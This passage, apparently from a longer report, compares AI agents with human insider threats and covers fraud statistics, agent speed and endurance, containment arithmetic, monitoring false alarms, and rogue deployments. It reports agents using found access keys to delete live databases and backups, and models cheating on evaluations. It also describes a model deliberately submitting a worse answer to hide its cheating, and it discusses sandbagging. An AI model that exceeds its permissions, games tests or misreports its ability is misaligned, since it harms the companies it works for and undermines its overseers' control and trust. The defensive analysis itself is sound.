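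People catch most of these insiders. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds ACFE studied, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Software is known to have detected the fraud in only 6% of the cases Cummings and colleagues studied. In the earlier study, someone other than the insider knew at least part of the plan in 85% of incidents, although many of those people were taking part or stood to benefit. Anyone who notices something odd can expose a human insider, even one who is good with computers.

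### Organisations that trusted their own staff

That protection weakens when an organisation assumes its staff are safe. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects such failures as a warning to managers of nuclear facilities. Its first lesson is not to assume that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere. Diamond mines and casinos expect some employees to steal. But organisations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite have reasons to keep praising their loyalty, and their managers may come to believe the praise.

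In 1984, after a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists, India's security services strengthened Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's protection against attack from outside. Some officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. Gandhi refused, saying that she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her own house. Two of those guards, one of them a long-serving favourite, assassinated her that October. Their jobs gave them access to her, so they had no security system to defeat.

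Bunn and Sagan also warn against relying on background checks, partly because people can change after an employer hires them. ACFE found that employers had checked 64% of fraud culprits before hiring them and that 88% of those checks raised no concern. In the cases for which Cummings and colleagues had dates, insiders started the fraud more than five years after being hired, on average. Many of these people may have had nothing to hide when they applied.

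Employees also learn the weak points of a security system by working near it. Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors on Thursdays, because work in the next building kept setting it off. Any employee planning a theft would have known which day to choose. An insider whom Randazzo and colleagues interviewed avoided acting at the ends of months, quarters and years because audits were more likely then.

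Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow, with interruptions, over about two decades at the FBI, had this advantage to an unusual degree. According to Bunn and Sagan, his post in counterintelligence let him react to investigations, and he searched the bureau's internal database for his own name to see whether he was a suspect. He also avoided transfers that would have required a lie-detector test. None of this took rare technical skill. The FBI identified him with the help of a Russian source, which suggests that its internal safeguards might otherwise have missed him for longer.

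In people, skill and access often come together, because organisations give the widest permissions to those who can run the systems. Edward Snowden's technical skill mattered partly because it had earned him a job with broad access, as a system administrator working for a contractor at the US National Security Agency. He copied a large number of classified documents, and by the time the agency could respond, he had left the country and given documents to journalists. A company deploying a model can separate skill from access, by giving a highly skilled model very little access or a mediocre one a great deal.

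### The insiders nobody counted

All these figures describe insiders who were caught. Randazzo and colleagues say their findings cannot be extended to unreported cases. Cummings and colleagues relied mostly on prosecutions, and many organisations never involve the police. In ACFE's survey, 46% of victims did not refer the case to law enforcement, and 35% of those cited fear of bad publicity. ACFE's sample includes cases that never reached a court, but ACFE asked each examiner for the largest fraud they had investigated in the period, counting only completed investigations with a culprit they were reasonably sure of. The typical loss in its sample is therefore probably higher than in fraud generally, and the sample leaves out anyone who was never identified.

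Undetected insiders are a more serious problem for the claim that harm needs little skill. If skilled people hide their actions better, clumsy insiders are overrepresented in the known cases, and 87% overstates the share of harmful acts that were simple, though nobody can say by how much. Hanssen, for example, would not have appeared in any count of known spies for most of his career.

Studies of insiders also leave out people who never tried to cause harm. Randazzo and colleagues found that 65% of the insiders they studied had not considered the possible consequences of what they did. But the sample excludes anyone whom fear of punishment stopped, so this figure can't show that such fear has little effect. Similarly, an employee who wanted to corrupt a trading system but didn't know how may have given up, or padded an expense claim instead. The studies can therefore show that many insiders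 needed little skill for the harm they did, but not how much other harm a lack of skill prevented.

### Where more skill would matter

For ordinary theft, the evidence still suggests that insiders are limited more by access than by skill. Most of the insiders in these studies could commit their frauds without greater skill, though it might have made some of the frauds larger or harder to trace. A payments clerk who gains authority over a second account can immediately steal more, whereas learning to program may not help the clerk at all. By the same reasoning, an AI model with authority to make payments could do serious damage even if it were no more capable than the clerk.

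Skill can also create access, so the two are harder to separate. Cummings and colleagues describe a lead software developer at a credit card company whose rewards program blocked corporate accounts from earning points. The developer guessed a colleague's password, installed a hidden way around the block, and linked personal accounts to several companies' cards. The fraud earned about 46 million points, and the developer converted some of them into $300,000 in cash. Someone with the same permissions but no programming ability could not have done this. Least privilege is therefore less reliable against a skilled insider.

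Sabotage required more skill than fraud. Technical staff committed all four acts of sabotage in the 2004 study. One former employee, angry about a bonus, had planted code that deleted 10 billion files on more than 1,300 of a financial company's servers, and the repairs cost about $3 million. Bunn and Sagan cite a separate study of computer sabotage in which insiders used their knowledge of security systems to create access routes their employers did not know about.

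A currency trader who had also studied computer science wrote much of the software that his bank used to record, confirm and audit trades. He designed it to hide his illegal trades and kept changing it to reduce the risk of detection. When auditors raised concerns, they had to take them to the trader's own supervisor, who told them to stop. He appears to be the trader whose falsified records cost an investment bank more than $600 million. He needed the supervisor's indulgence, but he also needed to understand both trading and programming, and most traders would have needed a programmer as an accomplice.

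Harm of this kind may be rare because few people have the necessary combination of skills, or because few want to commit it, since sabotage seldom pays as well as theft. The studies cannot separate these explanations. If lack of skill has been the main obstacle, a model competent in several fields would remove it, and the past rarity of such attacks would be little reason to expect them to stay rare.

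How much this matters depends on the harm. A model needs hardly any skill to leak a file it can already open, but agents setting up the kind of rogue deployment that METR studied would probably have to find computing power, keep their programs running and avoid monitoring, which takes several kinds of expertise.

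## Speed and endurance

Most of the bank insiders whom Cummings and colleagues studied stole slowly, over months or years. A model doesn't have to work that slowly, and Martin and Mercer warn that AI insiders could be "faster, cheaper, and better than human insiders".

"Faster" can mean that a model takes less time over each task, works while people sleep, or gets through a long task without losing track of its aim. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, an agent can run all weekend but produce little useful work because it misread its instructions on Saturday morning.

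### How fast a model acts

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of measurements, METR reports that AI agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the software tasks they complete successfully. It gives no exact figure because speed varies greatly with the set-up and with the company that runs the model. Agents write code faster than people, but METR attributes much of their lead to taking fewer actions. An agent can often write a working program in one attempt, where a programmer would write, test, look something up and revise. An agent that finishes in a fifth of the time may therefore leave a shorter record of its actions than the programmer would have.

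Agents are slower when they have to click through software designed for people. OpenAI's announcement of a new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports simulations in which the model took roughly 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took roughly 75 minutes and scored lower. These figures don't include a person's time, but they suggest that any fixed estimate of a model's speed will soon be out of date.

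### Working without rest

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrol missed more targets as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and report the rare jumps of twice the usual distance. The task was easy and the volunteers were not short of sleep, but *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that they missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

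Lack of sleep worsens performance further. In *Fatigue, Alcohol and Performance Impairment* (1997), Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid kept 40 people awake and tested their hand-eye coordination. After 17 hours awake, the volunteers performed about as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries.

Models have no counterpart to either effect. A model's weights stay the same however long it runs, so the hour makes no difference to how it responds to a given text. The text does build up during a session, and a model can lose details when it gets very long. An agent stops when it finishes, when it reaches a set limit, or when the money runs out.

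Companies already make heavy use of this endurance. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In October 2026, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. Much of that total comes from agents working in parallel, since more than two thirds of the researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, so it doesn't show how long any one agent kept going. The Rundown AI also notes that running time is a poor measure of the quality of the work.

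Tirelessness probably helps an insider less than one might expect, since the bank frauds took little stamina. Reviewers need stamina more, because searching an agent's actions for a rare harmful one is much like the task Mackworth's volunteers did, and the agent can keep acting long after a reviewer's attention has begun to fail.

### Staying on course

METR measures how much a model can do mainly by its "time horizon". METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person would need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unattended, and an agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in a fraction of that time.

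These horizons have lengthened quickly. At the start of 2026, the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, it published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

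The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Plausible time horizons for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its earlier set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that lasted eight hours or more, and most of the human times in the November set are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time hardly changed under any of the assumptions tried. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so equal multiples don't represent equal progress.

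Cheating also makes a model's ability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. Those runs are also direct evidence that an agent may break a rule that stands between it and a good score.

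Agents do worse on the work companies give them than on METR's original tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that software can check. An employee's work is seldom like that. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that the longest tasks agents could complete 80% of the time were about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

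OpenAI's two success rates also suggest how agents fail. If an agent had the same chance of going astray in every hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success. A 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would then imply about 21% on the longer ones, but the actual figure was 35%. The March figures show the same pattern, with an actual rate of 13% where this calculation gives about 5%. The comparison is rough because researchers choose which tasks to delegate, but METR's results are consistent with it. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Agents seem to fail largely because some tasks are beyond their ability, and less because longer tasks give them more chances to go astray. If a harmful plan is within a model's ability, the plan's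 length alone may not offer much protection.

Agents can still derail in long sessions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business, a very long job made of simple steps. Every model had some runs that collapsed. An agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and then rarely recover. The collapses did not coincide with the model's context window filling up, so lack of room for text doesn't explain them. Today's models are much better, and the failure rates are surely out of date. But the failures were unlike human tiredness, which builds up gradually and goes away with sleep.

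An insider working in secret also needs to be more reliable than a research agent, because a researcher can discard an agent's failed attempts, while a failed attempt at sabotage may leave evidence. The 80% horizon, or a stricter one, is therefore a better guide to covert plans than the 50% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. A model that can complete a week of programming half the time may be far from able to carry out a week of undetected sabotage, though crude destruction requires much less endurance.

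### A database gone in nine seconds

In April 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus in Cursor, a programming tool, was doing a routine task for a startup called PocketOS. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent came across an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the live database and deleted it, along with the backups that would normally have let the company undo the mistake. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds. The agent then wrote an apology.

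Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds. But the figure mostly reflects the speed of the computer, since an employee who sent the same command would have erased the data just as fast. The same is probably true of the case in TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, where the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted the files. The agent at PocketOS did not hesitate, whereas an employee who found an unfamiliar key might have asked a colleague what it was for, giving someone a chance to object.

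Agents can also make mistakes that people commonly make. In July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test copy and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data (Antipov, 2026). Antipov's title, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), quotes the model's own report. Neither this case nor the one at PocketOS involved any apparent malice, but both show how quickly a malicious agent with the same access could have done similar damage.

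### The arithmetic of containment

When harm builds up over time, a simple formula links speed to the time available for a response:

harm before containment = rate of harm × containment time

If an agent does harm 50 times as fast as a person, a company has to stop it in a fiftieth of the time to keep the loss the same. Ponemon Institute put the average containment time for insider incidents at 67 days. The agent would do as much harm in about 32 hours as the person would in 67 days. If it started at six on a Friday evening, it would reach that point by two on Sunday morning.

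The factor of 50 is an assumption. METR's "several times faster" would support a factor closer to five for a single agent, which would leave the company 13 days, though many copies working together could exceed 50. Rest also matters, because a full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. If the agent is 50 times as fast as the employee during working hours and never stops, it gains a further factor of 4.2, and the 32 hours shrink to less than eight.

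The choice of human benchmark matters just as much. IBM's 2026 study of all kinds of data breaches found that organizations took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain one, according to ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Deliberate frauds last longer. The table shows how soon a company would have to stop an agent in each case to keep the harm to what a person would have done.

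| Human benchmark | Time for a person | Agent 5 times as fast | Agent 50 times as fast | 50 times as fast in working hours, and never resting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider incidents (Ponemon Institute) | 67 days | 13 days | 32 hours | 8 hours |
| All data breaches (IBM) | 247 days | 49 days | 5 days | 28 hours |
| Median workplace fraud (ACFE) | 12 months | 73 days | 7 days | 42 hours |
| Average bank insider fraud (Cummings and colleagues) | 32 months | 6 months | 19 days | 5 days |

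The deadlines in the table run from eight hours to six months, so 32 hours is best taken as an illustration. Even so, every deadline in the last column is shorter than a week, so a monthly audit would miss them all.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to time, but the evidence on people is mixed. Ponemon Institute found that insider incidents cost organisations an average of $14.2 million when containment took less than 30 days and $21.9 million when it took more than 90. The cost rose by about half while containment time at least tripled. Those costs include investigation and repairs, so they are a rough measure of the damage. In ACFE's fraud cases, losses grew faster than duration, and the longest frauds typically cost 28 times as much as the shortest.

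The formula hardly applies to a single destructive act, because harm stops growing once there is nothing left to lose. At PocketOS the agent reached that point in nine seconds, so a security team that cut its containment time from 32 hours to one would have saved nothing. Likewise, a leaked secret document stays leaked however quickly the company finds the culprit. Only limits already in place could have helped, such as a key with narrower permissions or backups the agent couldn't reach.

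Other harms depend on outside events, so typing 50 times as fast would save only a few minutes. The accountant who put an invented employee on a payroll collected the money when the business paid its staff, and an agent running the same fraud would have to wait for the same paydays. A saboteur who hides a flaw in a program can't do any damage with it until the company releases the program.

The formula is a fair approximation for the remaining harms, which an agent can repeat at will, such as copying documents, altering records or planting small faults across many files.

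### The case for being slow

Successful human insiders have often worked slowly. The archetypal insider, as Martin and Mercer describe it in a RUSI commentary, is a spy who works secretly for a foreign intelligence agency for years. Cummings and colleagues found that bank insiders who proceeded "low and slow" did more damage and escaped detection for longer. The longest bank frauds involved fewer than two thefts a month, few enough to pass for ordinary business. An AI agent stealing 50 times as often would commit about 90 thefts a month, which a supervisor might well notice.

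An agent that can work 50 times as fast as any person can also choose to work slowly, but a model may not have years to spend. Robert Hanssen's spying at the FBI spanned about two decades, while Claude Opus 4.5's successor came out two and a half months after it. A company that keeps moving to the newest model cuts a long-running plan short, unless the replacement continues it.

Speed also helps defenders. A company can log every command an agent issues and have software examine each one as it happens, without the lapses of attention that Mackworth measured. Each harmful act is then another chance to catch the agent. Suppose a check has an independent 1% chance of noticing each harmful act. An agent that commits 58 of them, the average number of thefts in the longest bank frauds, would escape notice 56% of the time, while one that commits 500 would escape less than 1% of the time.

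The calculation assumes that each theft has an independent chance of being caught, but a disguise that gets one theft past the check will probably work for the next 57. METR's measurements also don't imply that an agent needs more actions than a person to cause the same harm, and it may need fewer.

However, Shlegeris and Stastny, writing for Redwood Research, argue that a few catastrophic acts can be hard to find among a model's many harmless ones. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, ten of them harmful, and a good automated check catches 90% of harmful actions while wrongly flagging one harmless action in a thousand. The check will catch nine of the ten, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be real. If the agents had taken only 10,000 actions, including the same ten harmful ones, the check would have raised about ten false alarms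 alongside the nine real ones.

The check detects harmful actions equally well however many harmless ones surround them, but the harmless ones set off false alarms, and someone has to find the correct alerts among these. People who spend their days dismissing false alarms will start to miss real ones. A second automated check could do most of the sorting, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

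Which argument is stronger depends on the kind of harm. An agent that has to repeat a small theft hundreds of times gives the defender hundreds of chances to catch it, and working faster only makes those chances come sooner. Shlegeris and Stastny's argument is stronger when the agent needs only one catastrophic act, because the defender gets a single chance to catch it and the agent's harmless work helps hide it.

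### Actions or the calendar

Whether a faster insider does more harm depends on what triggers detection. If software examines each action and defenders notice an insider after a certain number of harmful ones, they catch a faster agent proportionally sooner, and the total harm is the same at any speed. If detection instead takes a fixed amount of time, because it relies on a quarterly audit, a customer's complaint or a colleague's suspicion, the harm increases in direct proportion to the agent's speed.

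Organisations have mostly caught human insiders through tips and suspicious colleagues rather than software. If a company relies on the same methods to catch AI agents, a fast agent keeps the full advantage of its speed. Automated checks can remove most of that advantage, but there is still a delay between an alert and the response. If an alert arrives at two in the morning and nobody reads it until nine, an agent working at 50 times human pace gains the equivalent of 350 hours, or almost nine weeks of a person's full-time work. Software that suspends the agent as soon as it raises an alert would remove this delay, but it would also cause many needless interruptions if most alerts are false.

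METR's time horizons and OpenAI's success rates measure what agents can finish, so they cannot show whether speed favours the insider or the defender. A company could test this in a replica of its own systems by instructing agents to carry out the same harmful tasks at full speed and at reduced speeds, and recording how many harmful actions they completed before its defences stopped them. The defenders would be keeping up if that number stayed the same as the agents got faster, but the insider would be getting the whole advantage if it rose in proportion to their speed. Repeating the test with ten or a hundred times as much harmless work going on at the same time would show how much that work helps to hide the attack.

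## Breadth of skill across specialisms

Dividing a sensitive process among several people protects a company in two ways. Each person lacks permission to do the others' tasks, and usually lacks the knowledge too. Policies on separation of duties are written to control permissions. Most people train for years in one trade, so the knowledge barrier exists without any effort by the company and is easy to overlook. If a broadly skilled model does one of the tasks, only permissions prevent it from doing the others.

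### One employee in 10,000

Suppose that a payment fraud requires four specialisms: payment software, bookkeeping, database administration and auditing. One employee in ten is competent in each, and having one of these skills makes the others neither more nor less likely. The share of employees with all four is then

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

A company with 10,000 staff would employ about one person with all four skills, and that person would also have to be dishonest. If one employee in 100 were willing to commit the fraud, regardless of their skills, the company would need a million staff to expect one who was both able and willing. A model may have all four skills, in which case only its permissions would prevent it from committing the fraud.

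In practice, however, skills cluster. People who administer databases often understand the software that uses them, and the currency trader who hid his losses from his bank had studied computer science. The table shows how the human figure changes if employees who have one of the four skills are more likely than others to have the next.

| Chance that a person with the skills so far also has the next | Employees with all four |
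|---|---|
| 10% (no clustering) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30% | about 1 in 370 |
| 50% | 1 in 80 |

With strong clustering, the same company would employ 125 capable people instead of one. The barrier is then much weaker than simple multiplication suggests, but it still rules out almost 99% of the staff.

An employee who lacks a skill can also learn it or find an accomplice who has it, and AI has made learning quicker. Redwood Research notes that spies may become more capable with help from publicly available models. A bookkeeper can ask a chatbot at home how a database works without the employer seeing the question. This narrows the gap between the employee and the model by making the employee more dangerous, though the bookkeeper still has to understand the answers well enough to use them.

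Most of the bank insiders in the CERT studies needed no technical skill, so a lack of specialist knowledge matters most as a barrier to sabotage and to schemes like the trader's.

### What permissions can still do

A permission requirement restricts an expert as much as a novice. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from a career-advice nonprofit, reports that at Anthropic and OpenAI two users must approve any access to a model's weights. A model that knew exactly how the company stores the weights would still have to persuade somebody else to agree. In May 2026 Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and Meta had none that 80,000 Hours knew of.

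According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic describes a case from its own engineering work in which its model Claude diagnosed a fault in a data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use. An organisation that separates development from testing, as Missouri's policy requires, would have used at least two people for that work. Claude had the knowledge to do all of it, and only the approval was left to the engineer.

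Companies often weaken this barrier. 80,000 Hours reports that most people who use agents at technology companies let them inherit all of the user's permissions and act without asking. A broadly skilled agent with an employee's permissions can do things the employee was allowed to do but didn't know how to. Employers routinely grant more access than a person can use, and until now the unused access has carried little risk.

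Skill and permission are not fully independent barriers, because someone with enough skill can bypass a restriction, as the developer did with the limits of a credit card rewards program. Finding security flaws is one of models' strongest specialisms, so a model that lacks access to a system may be able to find a flaw that provides it.

A company's experience may therefore make its permissions look stronger than they are. If almost nobody on the staff could have exploited a badly set permission, years without an incident are weak evidence that it would hold against someone who could. The company would learn more by having a skilled tester try to exploit the permission.

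### What METR found at four companies

These arguments assume that models have broad skills. The most detailed outside study of the subject is METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered the internal agents that four AI companies had in February and March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the study's evidence, which included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. One challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure, and another was to work out how to imitate sunlight.

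Agents did best where they could easily check their own progress. They could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as finding security flaws or making programs run faster. MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, requires an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents succeeded on programs that would take a person weeks to recreate.

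The AI agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. METR, as quoted by 80,000 Hours, found "critical judgment errors that competent humans would have been unlikely to make". METR links these errors to a lack of feedback. An agent speeding up a program can try a change, time the result and try again. When attempts are slow, risky or hard to score, the agent can't improve this way, and developers also find it harder to train the skill.

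The agents of early 2026 were weakest when they had very little safe feedback. This matters a great deal for the comparison with a malicious employee, who has to work under those conditions to do harm in secret. A fraudster who tests whether the auditors notice something may not get another try.

The models also planned badly over long periods. METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 internet access, $5,000 and four days to make as much money as it could, and in four runs it made nothing. Many people would also fail at that, and 80,000 Hours gives no human score for comparison. Andon Labs found a clearer example when it put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then offered them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. A person with no retail experience would probably have avoided both errors.

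### Newer evidence

Models have improved unevenly since March. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar is presumably a minimum standard, which a design can meet without being useful.

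Epoch AI tested models on a wider range of office work, using 11 tasks from its own staff's work that included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. No model met its standard for an employee. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A game has a clear outcome and allows unlimited retries, so this is weak evidence about secret plans, but it does suggest that models' weakness at planning is not fixed.

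OpenAI estimates that, between 1 August and 18 October 2026, agents working inside the company succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). For writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users, the estimate was 25%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) treats the other 75% of these coding tasks as failures, but some may have succeeded after a person stepped in. The unaided rate is still the better guide to whether an agent could carry out a secret plan, because the agent couldn't ask its supervisor for help.

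Many engineers in the industry could do either kind of work, so a threefold difference is surprising. METR's explanation doesn't obviously account for it, since a company can test serving code for speed and correct output. Researchers may have given agents harder problems with serving code, and a person given the same jobs might also have done much better at one kind than the other.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights about the first stage of training. This is a small sample of opinion, but like METR's ratings, it suggests that judgement is improving from a low base.

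Nearly all this evidence comes from software and AI research. None of these studies measured how well a model combines bookkeeping with database administration and auditing, as the imaginary fraud requires. Epoch AI asked whether a model could replace an employee, whereas a fraud may require expertise in one specialism and only a beginner's competence in the other three.

### Whether one weak skill protects the employer

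One weak step can greatly lower the chance that a plan succeeds when every step is necessary. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of four steps, it has a 66% chance of completing them all. If its chance of completing one step falls to 25%, the rate that OpenAI reports for serving code, its chance of completing the whole plan falls to 18%. That chance would be lower still if a failed step alerted the defenders.

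METR's findings about rogue deployments fit this argument. To keep one going for weeks, agents would have to maintain their access, prepare replacements and survive an investigation that compared many separate records. A single serious mistake could expose the deployment. In early 2026, agents that could write excellent software still lacked the judgement and stealth to keep a rogue deployment going that long.

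However, an insider can choose a plan that avoids the difficult step. METR thought that the same agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, which required little more than the computing power their user could already access and the ability to set up machines with it. Human insiders also choose crimes that fit their abilities. The accountant who paid herself through an invented employee used her knowledge of payroll and didn't need to learn programming. A model with a dozen strong skills has far more plans to choose from than an accountant does, so a weakness in one skill rules out a smaller share of them.

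This reply works well when the model is weak at something like serving code, because few harmful plans require that skill. It works less well when the model has poor judgement, because choosing a plan requires judgement. A model that can't tell a good strategy from a bad one may pick an ambitious scheme and fail when a simpler one would have worked. Bank insiders chose well partly because they had spent years watching their employers' controls operate.

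A model doesn't need much judgement, though, to delete a database or leak a file that is already open. A person could also supply the skills a model lacks. For example, a dishonest manager who understands the company and its auditors, but can't program, could direct an agent that programs very well. Neither has all four skills from the imaginary fraud, but together they might. The manager would then be the malicious insider, and the agent would replace a skilled colleague who might have refused to help.

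Uneven skill therefore helps protect against plans that require long concealment and good decisions without feedback, but it offers little protection against simple destruction or theft. Even this protection may not last, because AI companies are working hard to improve strategic planning. 80,000 Hours considers it an open question whether scaling up present methods will be enough or developers will need new ones. METR tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

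### Skills the employer does not know about

A bookkeeper may have skills that their CV and work history don't show, such as programming, but they can't do anything that no human has ever done. An AI model used for bookkeeping also has all the other skills it learned in training. Nobody has a complete list of these, and they may include some that no human has.

People's skills tend to cluster, which weakens the knowledge barrier among them but also makes them easier to predict. Someone who struggles with simple programs is unlikely to be an expert at finding flaws in operating systems. Testing one of a model's skills reveals less about its others than the same test would for a person, so an employer has to run more tests to learn as much. A manager who had seen an agent fail repeatedly at serving code could easily underestimate how well it would monitor a training run.

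Most gaps in an employer's knowledge of a model's skills can be explained without deception. Perhaps nobody thought to test for a skill, or the testers gave the model poor instructions or too few tools. Results also go out of date when the company switches to a new model. An employer might have concluded from METR's tests in March that agents were poor strategists, but several newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

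Redwood Research is more worried about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests. It also mentions "exploration hacking", in which a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training, so training can't strengthen that behaviour and the developers never see what the model could have learned.

Some evidence suggests that models can manage how capable they appear. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which a model found the answer key for its own assessment, then submitted a deliberately worse answer because it reasoned that a perfect score might reveal its cheating. The model was hiding its cheating rather than its ability, which may have been lower than its score. But it still did what sandbagging requires, which is to give a worse answer than it could in order to influence what people believe.

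Cheating usually makes models look more capable than they are. On one programming task that METR had made very hard, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat about 80% of the time. Test scores can therefore be too high or too low, and the two errors have different consequences for someone assessing an insider. An employer that overestimates a model may waste money on precautions, while one that underestimates it may leave open a route it thought the model couldn't use.

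Tests are also better at showing that a model has a skill than that it lacks one. A single success without cheating shows the skill, but repeated failures may only mean that the testers used the wrong approach or that the model wasn't trying. So an employer can never be sure that a lack of knowledge still limits what a model can do. It can check which permissions it has granted, although it may miss a flaw in the software that enforces them.

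## Recall and knowledge of the codebase

To damage a particular organisation, an insider needs general skill, but also has to know where the valuable data is, which checks people take seriously, and which parts of a program could fail unnoticed. Employees learn this over years. Supposedly, an AI model doesn't need those years because it can read a company's whole codebase and recall it perfectly.

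That claim mixes up four kinds of memory. A model learns general knowledge in training. During a session, it can also use the text in its context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at once. An agent can look things up with tools, and it may have notes saved from earlier sessions.

| Kind of memory | What it holds about a company's code | How long it lasts | Typical failure |
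|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Public code, and internal code if someone trained the model on it | As long as the model is in use | Plausible inventions; nothing recent |
| Context window | Whatever the session has loaded | Until the session ends | Missed details in long texts |
| Look-up | Anything the agent may read | As long as the permission lasts | Searching for the wrong thing |
| Saved notes | Whatever earlier sessions wrote down | Until someone deletes them | Notes that are out of date or ignored |

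### What training leaves behind

Models can recite some passages that appeared many times in their training text. Their knowledge of rarer material is patchy, and they tend to fill the gaps with guesses. Martin and Mercer give the example of a model that recommends a book on AI security and names a real author who never wrote it. In code, the same failure might appear as a call to a function that doesn't exist.

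Training data also stops at a certain date, which OpenAI gives as 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. It can't include anything a company changed after that, and it normally includes no private code. But most companies build their systems partly from public software, and a model may have more knowledge of some of that software than the staff who installed it.

### A tenth of the code at a time

Developers measure context windows in tokens, which are short fragments of text. If a line of code takes about ten tokens, a large codebase of a million lines comes to

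1,000,000 lines × 10 tokens = 10,000,000 tokens

GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, but at most 922,000 can be input because the window also has to hold the model's output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of a million tokens, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists up to a million. Models like these can hold about a tenth of the codebase at once, and less when instructions and earlier results take up part of the window.

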